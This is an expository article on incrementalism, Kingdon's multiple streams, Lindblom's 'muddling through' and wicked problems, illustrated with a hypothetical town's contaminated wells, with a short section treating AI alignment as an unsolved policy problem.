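# Incrementalism and muddling through as policy responses to problems without a known solution

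## Two predictions about problems nobody knows how to solve

Incrementalism means making policy through a series of small changes to what already exists. The word also refers to the theory that governments usually work this way, or that they should. The political scientist Charles Lindblom set out the theory in 1959, calling it "muddling through", and scholars have argued since about how well it describes governments and how well it serves them. The argument is hardest to settle for problems that nobody knows how to solve, because a government cannot simply apply the best known remedy.

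Policy researchers have made two competing predictions about how governments respond to problems that nobody knows how to solve. The neglect hypothesis is that policymakers give little attention to problems for which no workable solution is available. The incremental prediction is that they make small changes, watch what happens and adjust, without waiting for anyone to find a complete solution.

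A hypothetical town finds an industrial solvent above the legal limit in its drinking water. Its engineers cannot trace the source, which might be a closed factory, a leaking tank under a filling station or somewhere nobody has thought to look. The council could respond in four ways, knowing equally little about the source in each case. It could note the report and return to the road budget, which would be neglect. It could declare a Year of Clean Water and appoint a committee with no money and no power to order tests. Political scientists call this symbolic policy: a measure that shows concern without being able to change the problem. It could take a small step by shutting the worst well, sampling the others every month and deciding what to do next when the results come in. Or it could act drastically by sealing every well and borrowing for thirty years to pipe in water from a river two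 valleys away.

### Kingdon's three streams

The neglect hypothesis draws most on the work of the American political scientist John Kingdon, who tried in a 1984 book to explain why some subjects win officials' attention and others do not. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, Kingdon used 23 case studies and 247 interviews, conducted between 1976 and 1979 with people in and around the US federal government who dealt with health and transport.

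Kingdon rejected the textbook sequence in which officials spot a problem, civil servants draw up the options and officials choose the best one. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, he treated these as three separate streams of activity that can run in any order. The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' notice. A laboratory result can add a condition to this stream, and a cluster of sick children would do it faster. Officials' attention jumps from one problem to another regardless of how serious each one is.

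The policy stream consists of proposals. Researchers, legislative staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts float ideas, criticise them and rework them, often for years. The ideas that last are those that specialists think would work, that fit those specialists' values, that have a tolerable expected cost, that the public would put up with, and that elected officials might be receptive to. The politics stream covers elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised groups, which affect whether the people in charge have a motive to act.

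Large changes come when the three streams meet during a brief "window of opportunity". Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" invest their own time and reputation in a proposal, keep it ready, and attach it to a suitable problem when the window opens.

Suppose the town's newspaper prints the test results, residents pack the council chamber and a newly elected mayor wants to act. The problem and the politics are in place, but the mayor has no proposal to put to a vote. Tracing the solvent would take a year or two, and within a month the school roof has fallen in and residents are complaining about that instead. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon as saying that once the window opens it is "too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Officials attend to a problem for weeks or months, while specialists need years or decades to develop a proposal for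 major change.

Something like this happened nationally with President Bill Clinton's health care initiative of 1993, which Kingdon discussed in the book's second edition. The public problem was plain and a new president wanted reform, but specialists had not agreed on a proposal. In SuperSummary's account, the issue became prominent in Washington and then had difficulty moving towards a decision. The case supports Kingdon's account of how issues stall, but because there were already several ideas for reforming health care, it is weaker evidence about problems for which nobody has a remedy.

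The argument so far explains why an issue without a proposal stalls. The neglect hypothesis adds that officials anticipate this and turn to other problems. Cairney writes that policymakers "will not dwell on problems that cannot be solved". Cairney and Zahariadis write more cautiously that rising and sustained attention "may only occur when policymakers know that a solution already exists". The two versions differ in what would refute them. A month of angry meetings about the water would be evidence against the claim that officials ignore unsolved problems altogether, but not against the claim that they soon stop attending to them.

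Kingdon's own account adds a complication. Many solutions exist before the problems they become attached to, because people develop them for other reasons and then look for a use. A pipe manufacturer might have pressed the town for a decade to replace its mains. The solvent gives the firm an opening, whether or not the old pipes contributed to the contamination. A problem nobody understands can therefore hold the council's attention for as long as somebody has a product to attach to it, and the council may buy new pipes and still have solvent in the water.

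The multiple streams framework is widely used, but wide use does not confirm it. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, counted 334 journal articles between 2014 and 2022 that applied the framework, covering 66 countries. It also reports a standing complaint that many applications fail to define or measure the key concepts. The neglect hypothesis depends on the concept of a "workable" solution. If an analyst decides that a proposal was workable because a government adopted it, the hypothesis cannot fail. A fair test would rate each problem's available solutions before looking at how much attention the problem got.

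### Wildavsky's remark

Aaron Wildavsky, a founder of policy analysis as an academic field, defined problems in terms of solutions. In *Policy Analysis Is What Information Systems Are Not*, a reissued chapter from the late 1970s, Wildavsky (2018) wrote that "A difficulty is not necessarily a problem". Whether it is one depends on what one can do about it and whether trying is worth the trouble. On this view, his inability to go to Mars was a longing. His inability to explain how the tides affect the stock market was not a problem either, unless he had a hypothesis about how to influence whatever links the two.

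This resembles the neglect hypothesis but differs in two ways. First, Wildavsky was advising analysts to turn a vague difficulty into something a particular organisation could act on, not predicting what politicians would notice. Second, he required only a *proposed* solution, or a hypothesis about what might help. The town meets that requirement once an engineer says that the solvent could be coming from the filling station and that a borehole beside it would show whether it is. On Wildavsky's terms, the council then has a problem worth working on, though it has no remedy.

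### Attention and action

Kingdon separated the subjects that officials are taking seriously from those they are about to decide on. Training material from Cochrane, the health research organisation, calls the first group the governmental agenda and the second, which is part of the first, the decision agenda. Herweg and colleagues, whose work Signé (2026) reviews in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, later built on this distinction. They divide the process into an "agenda window", in which a problem and a proposal come together, and a "decision window", in which politicians bargain over whether to adopt the result. An issue can get through the first window and fail at the second.

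The two predictions mostly concern different stages. The neglect hypothesis is about which problems officials attend to, and the incremental prediction is about the form their action takes once they do. A town could ignore a solvent in its well water for six years, then respond to a run of hospital admissions by closing one well and monitoring the rest. Researchers studying the town in the third year would correctly report neglect, and those studying it in the eighth would correctly report incrementalism.

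Kingdon's findings fit this division. He thought incrementalism described fairly well how specialists slowly develop proposals, but not how subjects rise and fall on the agenda, which often happened suddenly in the cases he studied. His account of policy windows also concerns major change, so it allows for small steps, such as an official ordering more frequent sampling, when no window is open and no complete solution is known.

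The predictions conflict on one point, whether officials will take up a problem that has no known solution. If the lack of a solution keeps them from taking it up, the small steps never start. But the lack of a solution should not deter officials who are willing to start with whatever modest measure is available. Which happens more often is an empirical question that the streams framework does not settle.

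Officials may also take small steps toward a solution they have already chosen. Signé describes "salami tactics", in which advocates cut a large reform into slices, and a related method of getting decision makers to commit to each piece before they can see the full change. If the mayor had privately settled on the river pipeline and asked the council first for a survey, then for a pumping station, the record would look incremental, but the incremental prediction is about steps that officials are prepared to revise.

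### Four meanings of "no solution"

When an expert tells officials that a problem has no solution, they may interpret the statement in any of four ways, each giving them a different reason to act or to ignore the problem.

The expert may mean that nobody has solved the problem yet. The engineers have not found the source, but they know how to look for it by drilling more test holes, comparing the chemistry and working upstream. The council can usefully pay for a search, and the uncertainty is about how long it will take.

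The expert may mean that nobody can ever solve the problem. Perhaps the solvent has soaked through the whole aquifer and no technique could get it out. Then money spent on a cure is wasted, and it makes more sense to find ways to live with the damage, such as treating the water at the tap. But saying this about a problem that could be solved later does harm, because it ends the search for a solution.

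The third possibility is that there is no *agreed* solution. Suppose the evidence points towards a factory that is still running. Half the town wants it shut, while the other half works there and wants filters. The two sides may not even agree on whether the problem is the chemical, the factory or the council that licensed it. Planning theorists call problems with no agreed formulation "wicked". More laboratory work will not resolve this kind of dispute, so the council has to bargain or take a side.

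Finally, there may be no solution the town can afford. A treatment plant would remove the solvent but cost ten times the annual budget. A grant or a cheaper filter could quickly change that, and in the meantime Kingdon's specialists would be producing what Cairney and Zahariadis call "slimmed down" versions of the solution.

Kingdon's tests for a proposal cover all four, since an idea can fail because it would not work, because people object to it or because it costs too much. This breadth helps explain why proposals fail, but it makes the tests less useful for examining the neglect hypothesis on problems nobody knows how to solve. An unaffordable treatment plant and an untraceable solvent would both count as cases of "no workable solution", though only the solvent is a case of ignorance.

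### What counts as a solution

Much of the disagreement between the two predictions is about the word "solve". The political scientist B. Guy Peters, introducing the reissue of Wildavsky's *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis* (2018), argues that governments do not solve major problems and at best make them less severe. His example is a new road, which lets more cars travel but leaves congestion about the same. In this view, policymaking is continuous, and a policy is like an experiment that a government runs with too little information. Officials make a budget every year, for example, so they can correct this year's mistakes in the next one.

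If a "solution" must end the problem for good, hardly any large public problem has one. The neglect hypothesis would then be plainly false, because governments give a great deal of attention to health and crime. If any useful next step counts, almost every problem has a solution, including the town's, since the council can always take another sample. The hypothesis would then be hard to disprove, but it would apply to almost nothing.

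The hypothesis needs a meaning in between to have any content. The obvious candidate is a proposal that specialists expect to reduce the problem noticeably at a price the government would pay. Shutting the worst well might qualify. Monthly sampling alone probably would not, although it is the kind of step that incrementalism predicts.

Peters also gives a reason to doubt that useful next steps are enough to hold politicians' interest. He observes that advocates have to promise that their policy will solve the problem, because politics "is not kind" to people who offer to make things a little better. A councillor who campaigns on two more boreholes and a review in the spring is at a disadvantage against one who promises clean water by Christmas. If that is right, officials could have good small steps available and still neglect the problem, or skip those steps in favour of a gesture or the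 pipeline.

### AI alignment as an unsolved problem

AI alignment is the task of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Developers have partial methods. They train a model on examples of good conduct, reward the answers that graders prefer, and test the result before release. Alignment is considered unsolved because these methods work imperfectly on present systems, and nobody has shown they would work on a system whose output people can no longer check. In the terms above, it is mainly a case of "not yet", though some people suspect it is a case of "never", and people also disagree about what would count as success. The town has a laboratory test that would show when its water is clean, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system is aligned when the system understands the test better than the testers do.

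There are useful next steps, such as funding research or requiring developers to report their test results, so the neglect hypothesis's implications for alignment depend on whether these steps count as a workable solution. It also matters which AI issues officials attend to. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that social media discussion of AI's economic side shaped the agenda of the US Congress. Discussion of its ethical side did not, even though policymakers' own attention to AI ethics was growing. Schiff's study did not measure alignment, but it suggests that more political talk about AI does not necessarily mean more attention to its unsolved problems.

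## Lindblom's incrementalism

The incremental prediction goes back to Lindblom's *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959), published in *Public Administration Review*. Lindblom, who had trained as an economist, began with an official who has to decide what to do about inflation, and described two ways of making the decision.

Lindblom illustrated the rational-comprehensive, or "root", method with an official setting policy on inflation. The official lists every value that inflation affects, such as full employment, business profits, the safety of small savings and the avoidance of a stock market crash. The official then ranks these values and works out how much of one is worth giving up for how much of another, which would take a huge enquiry into what citizens want. Next, the official lists every possible policy, from strict central control with no prices or markets to a free market with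 no public controls. The official uses economic theory to compare the policies and chooses the one that yields the most value overall.

In the method of "successive limited comparisons", or the "branch" method, an official adopts one fairly simple aim, such as keeping prices level, perhaps tempered by some concern for jobs, and knowingly ignores most other values. The official considers the few policies that come to mind, most of them familiar from old disputes, and predicts their effects mainly from the results of similar small steps in the past. One policy might keep prices steadier than another but carry a greater risk of unemployment. The official picks a policy and expects to repeat the process as conditions change.

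The names refer to where each method starts. An official using the root method goes back to fundamentals every time, while one using the branch method builds outward from existing policy.

### How the two methods differ

Lindblom contrasted the methods on five points, beginning with when officials settle their values. Under the root method they do so before looking at any policy, while under the branch method they choose values and policies together. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) argued that people do the latter all the time. Few analysts can say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they have particular policies to compare. A car buyer may not know that looks matter until choosing between two cars.

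The root method requires separating ends from means, which is hard when people support the same policy for different reasons. One politician may want a tax cut for its own sake, while another wants it as a means to full employment. Both would vote for it, but an official who insisted that they first agree on whether it was an end or a means could prevent the deal.

The two methods also differ in how analysts judge a policy. Under the root method, a good policy is the one they can show to be the best means to a stated end, while under the branch method the usual test is that they agree on the policy itself, whatever their reasons. Lindblom's example is a sales tax, which people with quite different values might all support. But agreement is weak evidence that a policy will work. Lindblom observed that decision-makers sometimes agree because they share a prejudice or have all missed the same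 issue.

The root method also tries to cover every important factor, while the branch method deliberately leaves out important consequences, options and values. Lindblom defended these omissions by pointing to the limits of the human mind. The US federal budget of his day ran to 2,000 pages, with thousands more pages of committee hearings, and he doubted that any person or committee could make all the comparisons it required. Dividing up the work helps, but somebody still has to fit the parts together. He quoted Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who thought a simple mathematical model could capture most of what mattered in controlling traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but almost none of what mattered in a major foreign policy decision.

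The last difference is in the use of theory. An official using the root method often relies heavily on theory, while one using the branch method replaces most of it with the record of past steps. The branch method therefore suits an unsolved problem less well than it suits inflation. Governments had long adjusted taxes and interest rates, so Lindblom's official had a record to consult. The town with solvent in its wells has no earlier solvent policies to build on. Its council can still take a small step, but it has less evidence for predicting the result.

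### The corrections of 1979

Lindblom returned to the subject in the same journal twenty years later, in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*. He thought that he and his critics had used "incrementalism" to mean both small changes in policy and certain ways of analysing policy. The size of a change is weak evidence of how policymakers decided on it. A central bank can move interest rates by a quarter of a point after months of elaborate modelling, while a government can freeze every price in the country overnight after almost no analysis.

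He then distinguished three kinds of incremental analysis, each broader than the one before:

- Simple incremental analysis means considering only options that differ slightly from current policy.
- Disjointed incrementalism is a set of simplifying methods that support one another, including simple incremental analysis.
- Strategic analysis is the use of any thoughtfully chosen shortcut for a problem too complex to analyse completely, including disjointed incrementalism.

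In 1979 Lindblom recommended that analysts aim for strategic analysis, a broad category that includes shortcuts that do not require small changes. Two that he had discussed in 1961 are "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for searching until an option is good enough, and planning around a bottleneck, in which wartime planners organised everything by the scarcest resource. An argument against taking only small steps therefore does not refute him.

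He had worked out disjointed incrementalism with the philosopher David Braybrooke in their 1963 book *A Strategy of Decision*. In its 1979 form it consists of six methods:

- Analysts consider only a few policies, most of them fairly familiar.
- They work out goals and facts together instead of settling the goals first.
- They look for ills to cure more than for ideals to reach.
- They proceed by trial, error and revised trial.
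- They examine some of the important consequences of each policy and leave out others.
- Many participants, each with interests of their own, share the analytical work.

A council following all six would compare filtering the worst well with shutting it. It would try to get the solvent below the legal limit without first agreeing on an ideal water system. It would sample every month and change course if the readings rose. It would not study the effect on house prices, and it would leave the hospital, the brewery and the filling station owner to investigate whatever worried them.

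Braybrooke and Lindblom also described where the strategy applies, sorting decisions by how well people understand the situation and how large a change they are making. They matched the comprehensive method to small, well-understood changes, such as many technical decisions in administration, and disjointed incrementalism to small changes that people understand poorly. They offered no worked-out method for large, poorly understood changes, such as those made in wars, revolutions and crises.

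A problem without a known solution is almost by definition poorly understood. Braybrooke and Lindblom's case for incrementalism therefore applies to it if small changes will do some good. They acknowledged that they had no method to offer officials when only a large change would help.

### Partisan mutual adjustment

Lindblom relied on partisan mutual adjustment to bring in the important considerations that each analyst leaves out. In this process, many participants coordinate through bargaining and persuasion, without a central plan. He used "partisans" to mean anyone pursuing their own purposes, including agencies, firms and churches as well as political parties.

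Lindblom used a road-building programme to show how somebody attends to each value sooner or later, even though nobody weighs them all together. A president and some advisers want more highways for defence, for economic development and to relieve congestion. They ignore the owners of toll roads, the homes in the way and the division of money among the states. By the time the plan reaches Congress, the states and toll-road authorities have spoken up, and the planners change it to win their support. Years later, churches notice people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to counter the trend.

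The model resembles a market, in which buyers and sellers adjust to one another and no one sets the overall result. Lindblom credited Michael Polanyi, who had tried to generalise from market coordination, with the best account of the mechanism. Each decision-maker keeps adjusting to the others' positions until nobody needs to adjust further.

Lindblom therefore claimed that a society can reduce a problem without understanding it, because people can respond to the part that affects them. His churches can try to fill their pews without connecting the empty seats to the road programme. In the town, the brewery might install carbon filters to protect its beer, an insurer might refuse to cover the filling station until the owner replaces the old tanks, and the hospital might bring in water by lorry. Residents would then swallow less solvent, even though nobody yet knew where it came from. If officials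 and others often act this way, the lack of a known solution is a poor reason to expect that a problem will be neglected.

The claim holds only if participants can tell whether their own position is improving, and the brewery can do that only because it can test its water. Adjustment can also move a problem somewhere else. A farmer who drills a private well to avoid the town supply may draw the solvent towards a neighbour's well.

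Incrementalism also needs somebody to defend each value. In 1959 Lindblom claimed that almost every important interest had its watchdog. That was optimistic even for the United States, and it is least plausible for people who do not know they are at risk. The churches in his own example noticed the harm only after years had passed, and he accepted that a decade might pass before anyone acted on a neglected value. Such a delay may be tolerable when harm is slow, but when harm is fast it could be enough to reject the method.

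Pal (2011) raises a different difficulty in *Assessing incrementalism*. Lindblom pictured participants as separate units that react when they collide, but networks share information and coordinate with their members over long periods. Pal's example is the Climate Action Network, which linked 450 organisations worldwide and pressed for large changes. More participants may therefore mean more pressure for bold policy, whereas Lindblom's account suggests they would produce caution.

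### How fast small steps can go

Early critics, including Yehezkel Dror in 1964 and Amitai Etzioni in 1967, worried that Lindblom was endorsing a conservative, piecemeal way of governing. Lindblom replied in 1979 that the speed of change is the size of each step multiplied by how often governments take one, so frequent small steps can bring change faster than rare large ones.

Suppose one council raises the town's spending on water filtration by 1% every month, while another argues for four years and then passes a single reform that raises it by 10%. Each monthly increase applies to a total that has already grown, so after four years the first council is spending about 61% more (1.01^48 ≈ 1.61), rather than the 48% that simple addition would give. It passes the 10% mark in its tenth month.

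The advantage disappears if the steps come less often. A 1% increase every three months gives 17% after four years, but one every six months gives about 8%, which is less than the single reform. The calculation also assumes that every step goes in the same direction. A council that raises spending one month and cuts it the next takes just as many steps but ends up about where it started. Lindblom's arithmetic shows that small steps can produce fast change, but whether they do depends on politics.

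Lindblom expected small steps to be easier to take because they provoke less opposition than a sweeping proposal. He blamed the fact that governments so often move slowly anyway on the number of people who can block a change. American government gives vetoes to both houses of Congress, the president, the courts and the states. He also blamed the power of business, which he had analysed in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*. Governments depend on firms to invest and employ people, but they mostly cannot order firms to do so and have to offer inducements instead. When officials expect a measure to drive investment away, they may drop it before anyone lobbies against it. Lindblom therefore saw the slowness as a failure of the surrounding politics, and his remedy would have been more frequent small steps.

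Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, argues that Lindblom paid too little attention to the option of doing nothing, and turns to the political scientist George Tsebelis for a theory of inaction. Tsebelis defines a "veto player" as anyone who must agree to a change for it to happen. In his theory, policy can move only to positions that every veto player prefers to the current one, so adding veto players can reduce the range of possible changes but never expand it.

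For example, a factory's permit might let it discharge 10 litres of solvent a week, with each party preferring whichever limit is closer to its own ideal. The residents' association would like 2 litres, so it prefers anything below 10 to the present limit. The factory's managers would like 8 litres, to earn some credit for cleaning up, so they prefer anything between 6 and 10. The two sides can therefore agree on any figure in that range. If a trade association whose ideal is 9.5 litres must also consent, the range shrinks to between 9 and 10. If a supplier who would like the factory to discharge 12 litres must consent as well, no change can pass.

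The theory supports Lindblom's view that vetoes slow change, but it does not predict his stream of small adjustments. As Atkinson points out, veto players in this model are not cautious. They can make any change they all accept in one move, and otherwise policy stays the same. Many vetoes may therefore produce long periods without policy change, which is not incrementalism in any of Lindblom's senses.

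### Description and advice

Lindblom argued that governments usually make complex policy through successive limited comparisons. He also argued that they should do so, and do it better. The first claim is a description and the second is advice, and they need separate evidence because a person could accept either one and reject the other.

Lindblom's description of policymaking best fits the political system he had in mind. He wrote in 1959 that the two main American parties agreed on fundamentals and offered policies that differed only on relatively small points. Pal doubts that such agreement existed even then, given American conflicts over race and equality, or that it exists now. *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* also attributes small steps to limited knowledge. Limited knowledge makes a careful official cautious, but an official who knows equally little and needs to look decisive before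 an election might try a very large change. According to *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, an encyclopedia entry, later researchers found that major departures from existing policy can follow crises or mass public arousal. Scholars have tested Lindblom's description mostly on government budgets, with mixed results.

Lindblom's advice rests mainly on the weakness of the alternative. If no one can analyze inflation comprehensively, telling officials to try will not improve policy and may make it worse. He wrote in 1959 that policies made by the branch method would continue to be as foolish as they were wise. He was equally guarded about partisan mutual adjustment, writing in 1965 that "a general endorsement of it seems as misplaced as a general condemnation".

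Atkinson thinks the advice has lost some of its appeal since then, though it still looks good where officials know little about what an intervention will do. It looks poor where power is very unequal, because small adjustments suit those who already do well. Atkinson also finds it hard to imagine a measured response that would be adequate to the collapse of a cod fishery. Evidence that governments take small steps on unsolved problems would support the incremental prediction, which is about what they do, but it would not show that the steps are enough.

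### Correcting mistakes

Much of Lindblom's advice depends on his 1959 argument that a succession of small steps protects officials from lasting mistakes. Officials know something about the likely effects of each step because they have taken similar ones before. They do not have to predict the results of a great leap because they never expect one policy to settle the matter. As they take each new step, they can test the predictions they made for the last one. They can also often correct an error fairly quickly, and more quickly than if policy moved in large steps spaced far apart.

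Lindblom claimed that officials could often remedy errors, and in a 1953 book with the political scientist Robert Dahl he had also listed reversibility among the advantages of incrementalism. Pal distinguishes reversing a policy, which means withdrawing it, from remedying an error, which means doing something about the damage, perhaps by adding another policy. Pal also argues that both get harder with time. Lindblom's own example in 1965 was a traffic engineer who makes some streets one-way to relieve congestion. The engineer could in principle turn the signs round a year later, but decisions gain supporters, and shopkeepers who had gained customers from the new traffic would object.

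Lindblom wanted small steps to be easy to correct, but he also wanted them to add up to large changes. He did not resolve the tension between these aims. As the steps add up, more people and institutions depend on them, and going back becomes harder.

Some small steps are irreversible from the start. Suppose the town's contractor drills a narrow test hole through the clay layer that had kept the solvent out of a deeper water source. The job takes an afternoon and costs little, but the solvent runs down the hole, and sealing it the next day does not bring the solvent back. Putting the whole town on bottled water for a month is a much larger measure, but it leaves almost nothing to undo. A step is reversible if officials can withdraw or correct both it and its effects at acceptable cost, and its size is only a rough guide to whether they can.

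The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching page on the 1959 article, advises keeping future options open and building measures of success and review dates into a programme from the start. Officials who do neither may take small steps for years without correcting their errors, because they will learn of them late or not at all.

### Local bests, vague sizes and better analysis

One objection is that a search by small steps can get stuck. Suppose the council makes a small improvement to its wells each spring, such as filtering one or pumping less from another. The water gets cleaner until no small change helps any more. Mathematicians call this point a local optimum, meaning that it is better than everything near it but may be much worse than something further away. A river two valleys away would supply better water, but the first mile of pipe would cost money and deliver nothing,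 so a council that judged each mile by its immediate results would never lay it.

Lindblom conceded in 1959 that officials using the branch method may overlook an excellent policy because the chain of past steps did not suggest it. He had two partial answers. The first was that participants with different interests start their searches from different places, so one of them may be searching closer to the better policy. The second, from 1979, was that analysts should add speculative and even utopian thinking about distant possibilities to their study of nearby ones. Neither guarantees that anyone finds the better policy or gets a hearing for it.

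The strength of the objection depends on what people know. If a council knows about the river, continuing to tinker with its wells is an avoidable mistake. If nobody knows whether a better supply exists, the comprehensive method cannot find one either, and the sensible response is to put some resources into looking, which could itself be a small step.

A second complaint concerns the word "small". In 1979 Lindblom treated the size of a change as a matter of degree and gave examples from banking. Changing the central bank's interest rate is extremely incremental, adopting that rate as a policy tool is less so, and creating the Federal Reserve was less so again. Abolishing money is not incremental at all. He thought it did not matter where anyone drew the line. That is reasonable if incrementalism is advice, but it is a serious weakness if incrementalism is a prediction, because if creating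 a central bank counts as incremental, few government actions will count against the theory.

Budget researchers have disagreed about how small a change must be to count as incremental. Dempster and Wildavsky (1979) argued in *On Change* that there is "no magic size" for an increment and proposed ignoring size altogether. They called a budget incremental when its yearly change is regular, and non-incremental when the change is irregular. By this definition, an agency whose budget grows by 12% every year is incremental, while one that gets increases of 2%, 2% and then 12% is not, although its budget has grown less. The definition is clear and useful for detecting when the process behind a budget has shifted, but it has little to do with whether officials are feeling their way through a problem they do not understand. In 1990, William Berry reviewed the meanings that budget scholars had given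 to "incrementalism" and concluded that there were too many for a single concept. Two studies that report incrementalism may therefore have measured different things.

A final objection is that times have changed. Lindblom had argued that officials lacked the intellectual and computing capacity for comprehensive analysis. In a 2010 article published alongside a reprint of Lindblom's original, Ronald Scott argued that more rigorous analysis had since become possible and desirable, and could leave less to muddling. He also distinguished analysing a policy from carrying it out. Officials might analyse a policy thoroughly and still need to proceed by small steps, because a complex political system changes as they act on it.

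Scott's argument addresses only part of Lindblom's. More computing power helps with the 2,000-page budget, but it does not settle how much unemployment to accept for steadier prices, or whether a tax cut is an end or a means. Lindblom based his case as much on disagreement about values as on the limits of the mind. Computing power also helps most where analysts already know how the parts of a problem fit together, so it would have improved Hitch's model of the bridge sooner than his model of foreign policy.

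### What has survived

Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, reviewed Lindblom's theory for the journal that had published it. Although the 1959 article had by then collected 8,431 citations on Google Scholar, Bendor called it a spent intellectual force because scholars of public administration cited it without building on it. He attributed this to their misreading it as a description of government, when Lindblom was mostly doing applied theory, which is designed to help people solve complex problems.

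Bendor judges the two halves of that theory separately. In Bendor's view, Lindblom's case against the comprehensive method still holds up well, and evidence has grown since 1959 that individuals can work out only so much and that conflicting preferences affect policy. If Bendor is right, there is more evidence against Scott's objection now than there was in 1959.

Hardly anyone now uses disjointed incrementalism, Lindblom's positive proposal, as a complete strategy, but Bendor finds three of its parts thriving, especially in applied fields such as computer science and operations research. The three parts are searching near the current position, adapting through repeated attempts, and drawing on many minds at once. For example, a program uses the first two when it shortens a delivery route by repeatedly swapping two stops and keeping each swap that helps. People in these fields often combine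 Lindblom's shortcuts with optimisation by choosing the best of the options they have examined, a rule taken from the comprehensive method he was trying to replace.

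## Wicked problems, and what their theorists say about small steps

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, professors of design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley, used the term "wicked" for problems that people cannot agree how to describe. They rejected comprehensive planning as firmly as Lindblom had, but also criticised incrementalism by name. Later writers on wicked problems have mostly been more favourable to small steps, though they disagree about whether the steps should be easy to undo.

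### Tame and wicked problems

Rittel and Webber wanted to explain why the American public had turned against planners, teachers and social workers just as these professions seemed to be getting good at their jobs. They argued that the professions had finished the easier work of paving streets, building sewers and piping clean water into nearly every building, goals on which most people had agreed. When the professions moved on to poverty, crime and the fair distribution of public services, they kept using methods from science and engineering that did not fit these problems.

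Those methods suit what Rittel and Webber called "tame" problems, which may be extremely hard but have a clear goal and a solution people can check. Their examples were solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound and finding checkmate in five moves.

Wicked problems have no clear goal and no clear test of a solution. Rittel and Webber thought nearly all public policy issues were wicked, including where to put a freeway, how to adjust a tax rate and how to change a school curriculum. By "wicked" they meant something like "malignant" or "tricky", with no suggestion of evil intent. But they thought it morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as if it were tame.

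They listed ten properties:

1. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation.
2. It has no stopping rule, meaning no point at which the work is finished.
3. Solutions are good or bad, rather than true or false.
4. There is no immediate test of a solution, and no final one.
5. Every solution is a "one-shot operation" with lasting consequences.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions.
7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique.
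8. Every wicked problem can be seen as a symptom of another problem.
9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong.

### The properties that favour small steps

Rittel and Webber used poverty to illustrate why wicked problems have no definitive formulation. If poverty means low income, a planner has to ask what causes low income. The cause might be a weak regional economy, a lack of skills among workers, or poor health. A lack of skills extends the problem to the schools, and the planner then has to ask what is wrong with them. Poor health extends it to the medical services. Each diagnosis implies a remedy, so planners cannot collect all the relevant facts before they have some idea of what they might do.

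Lindblom had similarly argued that officials discover values while comparing policies. Rittel and Webber extended this point to the problem itself. They concluded that the textbook sequence of understanding a problem, gathering information, analysing it and then solving it does not work for wicked problems. If people come to understand a problem partly by trying to treat it, officials who wait for full understanding will never start, and a modest first attempt is a reasonable way to learn.

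Wicked problems also suit repeated small changes because they have no stopping rule. Unlike a chess player solving a puzzle, a planner cannot tell when the problem is solved, and stops when time, money or patience runs out. Rittel and Webber wrote of social problems that "at best they are only re-solved", again and again. A government that expects to return to a problem every year loses little by doing only part of the work this year.

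Lindblom's method also suits wicked problems because their solutions are good or bad rather than true or false. Qualified chemists can check a proposed formula and will normally agree on whether it is right, but the many people entitled to judge a freeway will differ according to their interests and values. They can usually say only that one plan is better than another, or good enough, which is all the method requires.

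The impossibility of listing every solution supports Lindblom's case less clearly. Rittel and Webber suggested disarming the police, repealing the laws against car theft and giving free loot to would-be thieves to show that no rules limit the options for reducing street crime. An official who had to consider every option would never finish, which is a problem for the comprehensive method. But an official who considered only slight changes to current policing would miss most of these ideas, including any good ones.

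The political scientist Falk Daviter (2017), in *Coping, taming or solving*, points out that Braybrooke and Lindblom had described much of this ten years before Rittel and Webber. Braybrooke and Lindblom wrote about problems that look different as attention shifts, facts that analysts cannot separate from values, and clusters of interlocked problems. The two pairs largely agreed on why comprehensive planning fails.

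### The properties that count against them

Lindblom's method requires officials to learn from each step, which several of the ten properties make difficult. A solution to a wicked problem has consequences over a very long period, so later harm may outweigh an early success. The town with solvent in its wells can find out within a month whether a filter works, but it will take much longer to learn whether the cost of the filters drives away the brewery.

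Because each wicked problem is unique, an official can never be sure that the last small step is a good guide to the next one. This makes the record of past steps, which Lindblom used in place of theory, less reliable. Rittel and Webber warned that a city planning a subway should not simply copy San Francisco's, even if the two cities look alike, because a difference in commuting habits could matter more than all the similarities.

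The variety of possible explanations is even more damaging. Suppose a city blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Over the next few years arrests rise, and offences also rise, but slightly more slowly than the national economy grows. Supporters of the policy can say that crime would have risen even more without the new officers, that an unusual number of criminals moved in, or that it is too early to tell. They can also count the extra arrests as the success. Rittel and Webber concluded that nobody can decisively test such a hypothesis. The city's officials may still disagree about how to interpret the result, even though they took a step and watched what happened, as Lindblom advised.

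Planners, unlike scientists, are also held responsible for how their errors affect people's lives. Rittel and Webber cited the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists offer hypotheses for others to refute, so nobody blames a scientist whose honest hypothesis turns out to be false. Officials who expect blame for a failed trial have a reason to avoid trials, or to avoid finding out how they went.

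Of the properties Rittel and Webber attributed to wicked problems, the one that conflicts most directly with Lindblom is that every attempted solution has lasting effects. Their example was the freeway, which a city cannot build as a test and then easily correct. A trial school curriculum likewise affects its pupils into adult life. Attempts to reverse such decisions create further wicked problems. Rittel and Webber therefore denied that wicked problems offer any opportunity to learn by trial and error, which was central to Lindblom's method.

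Rittel and Webber overstated how irreversible responses to wicked problems are. A freeway is one of the hardest things for a city to undo, while a change to the timing of traffic lights is one of the easiest, and both are responses to congestion. Their curriculum example is better, because a school could try a new curriculum on a small scale. Trying it in one class instead of across the country harms fewer children if it fails, but the harm to them is still irreversible because they cannot get the school year back.

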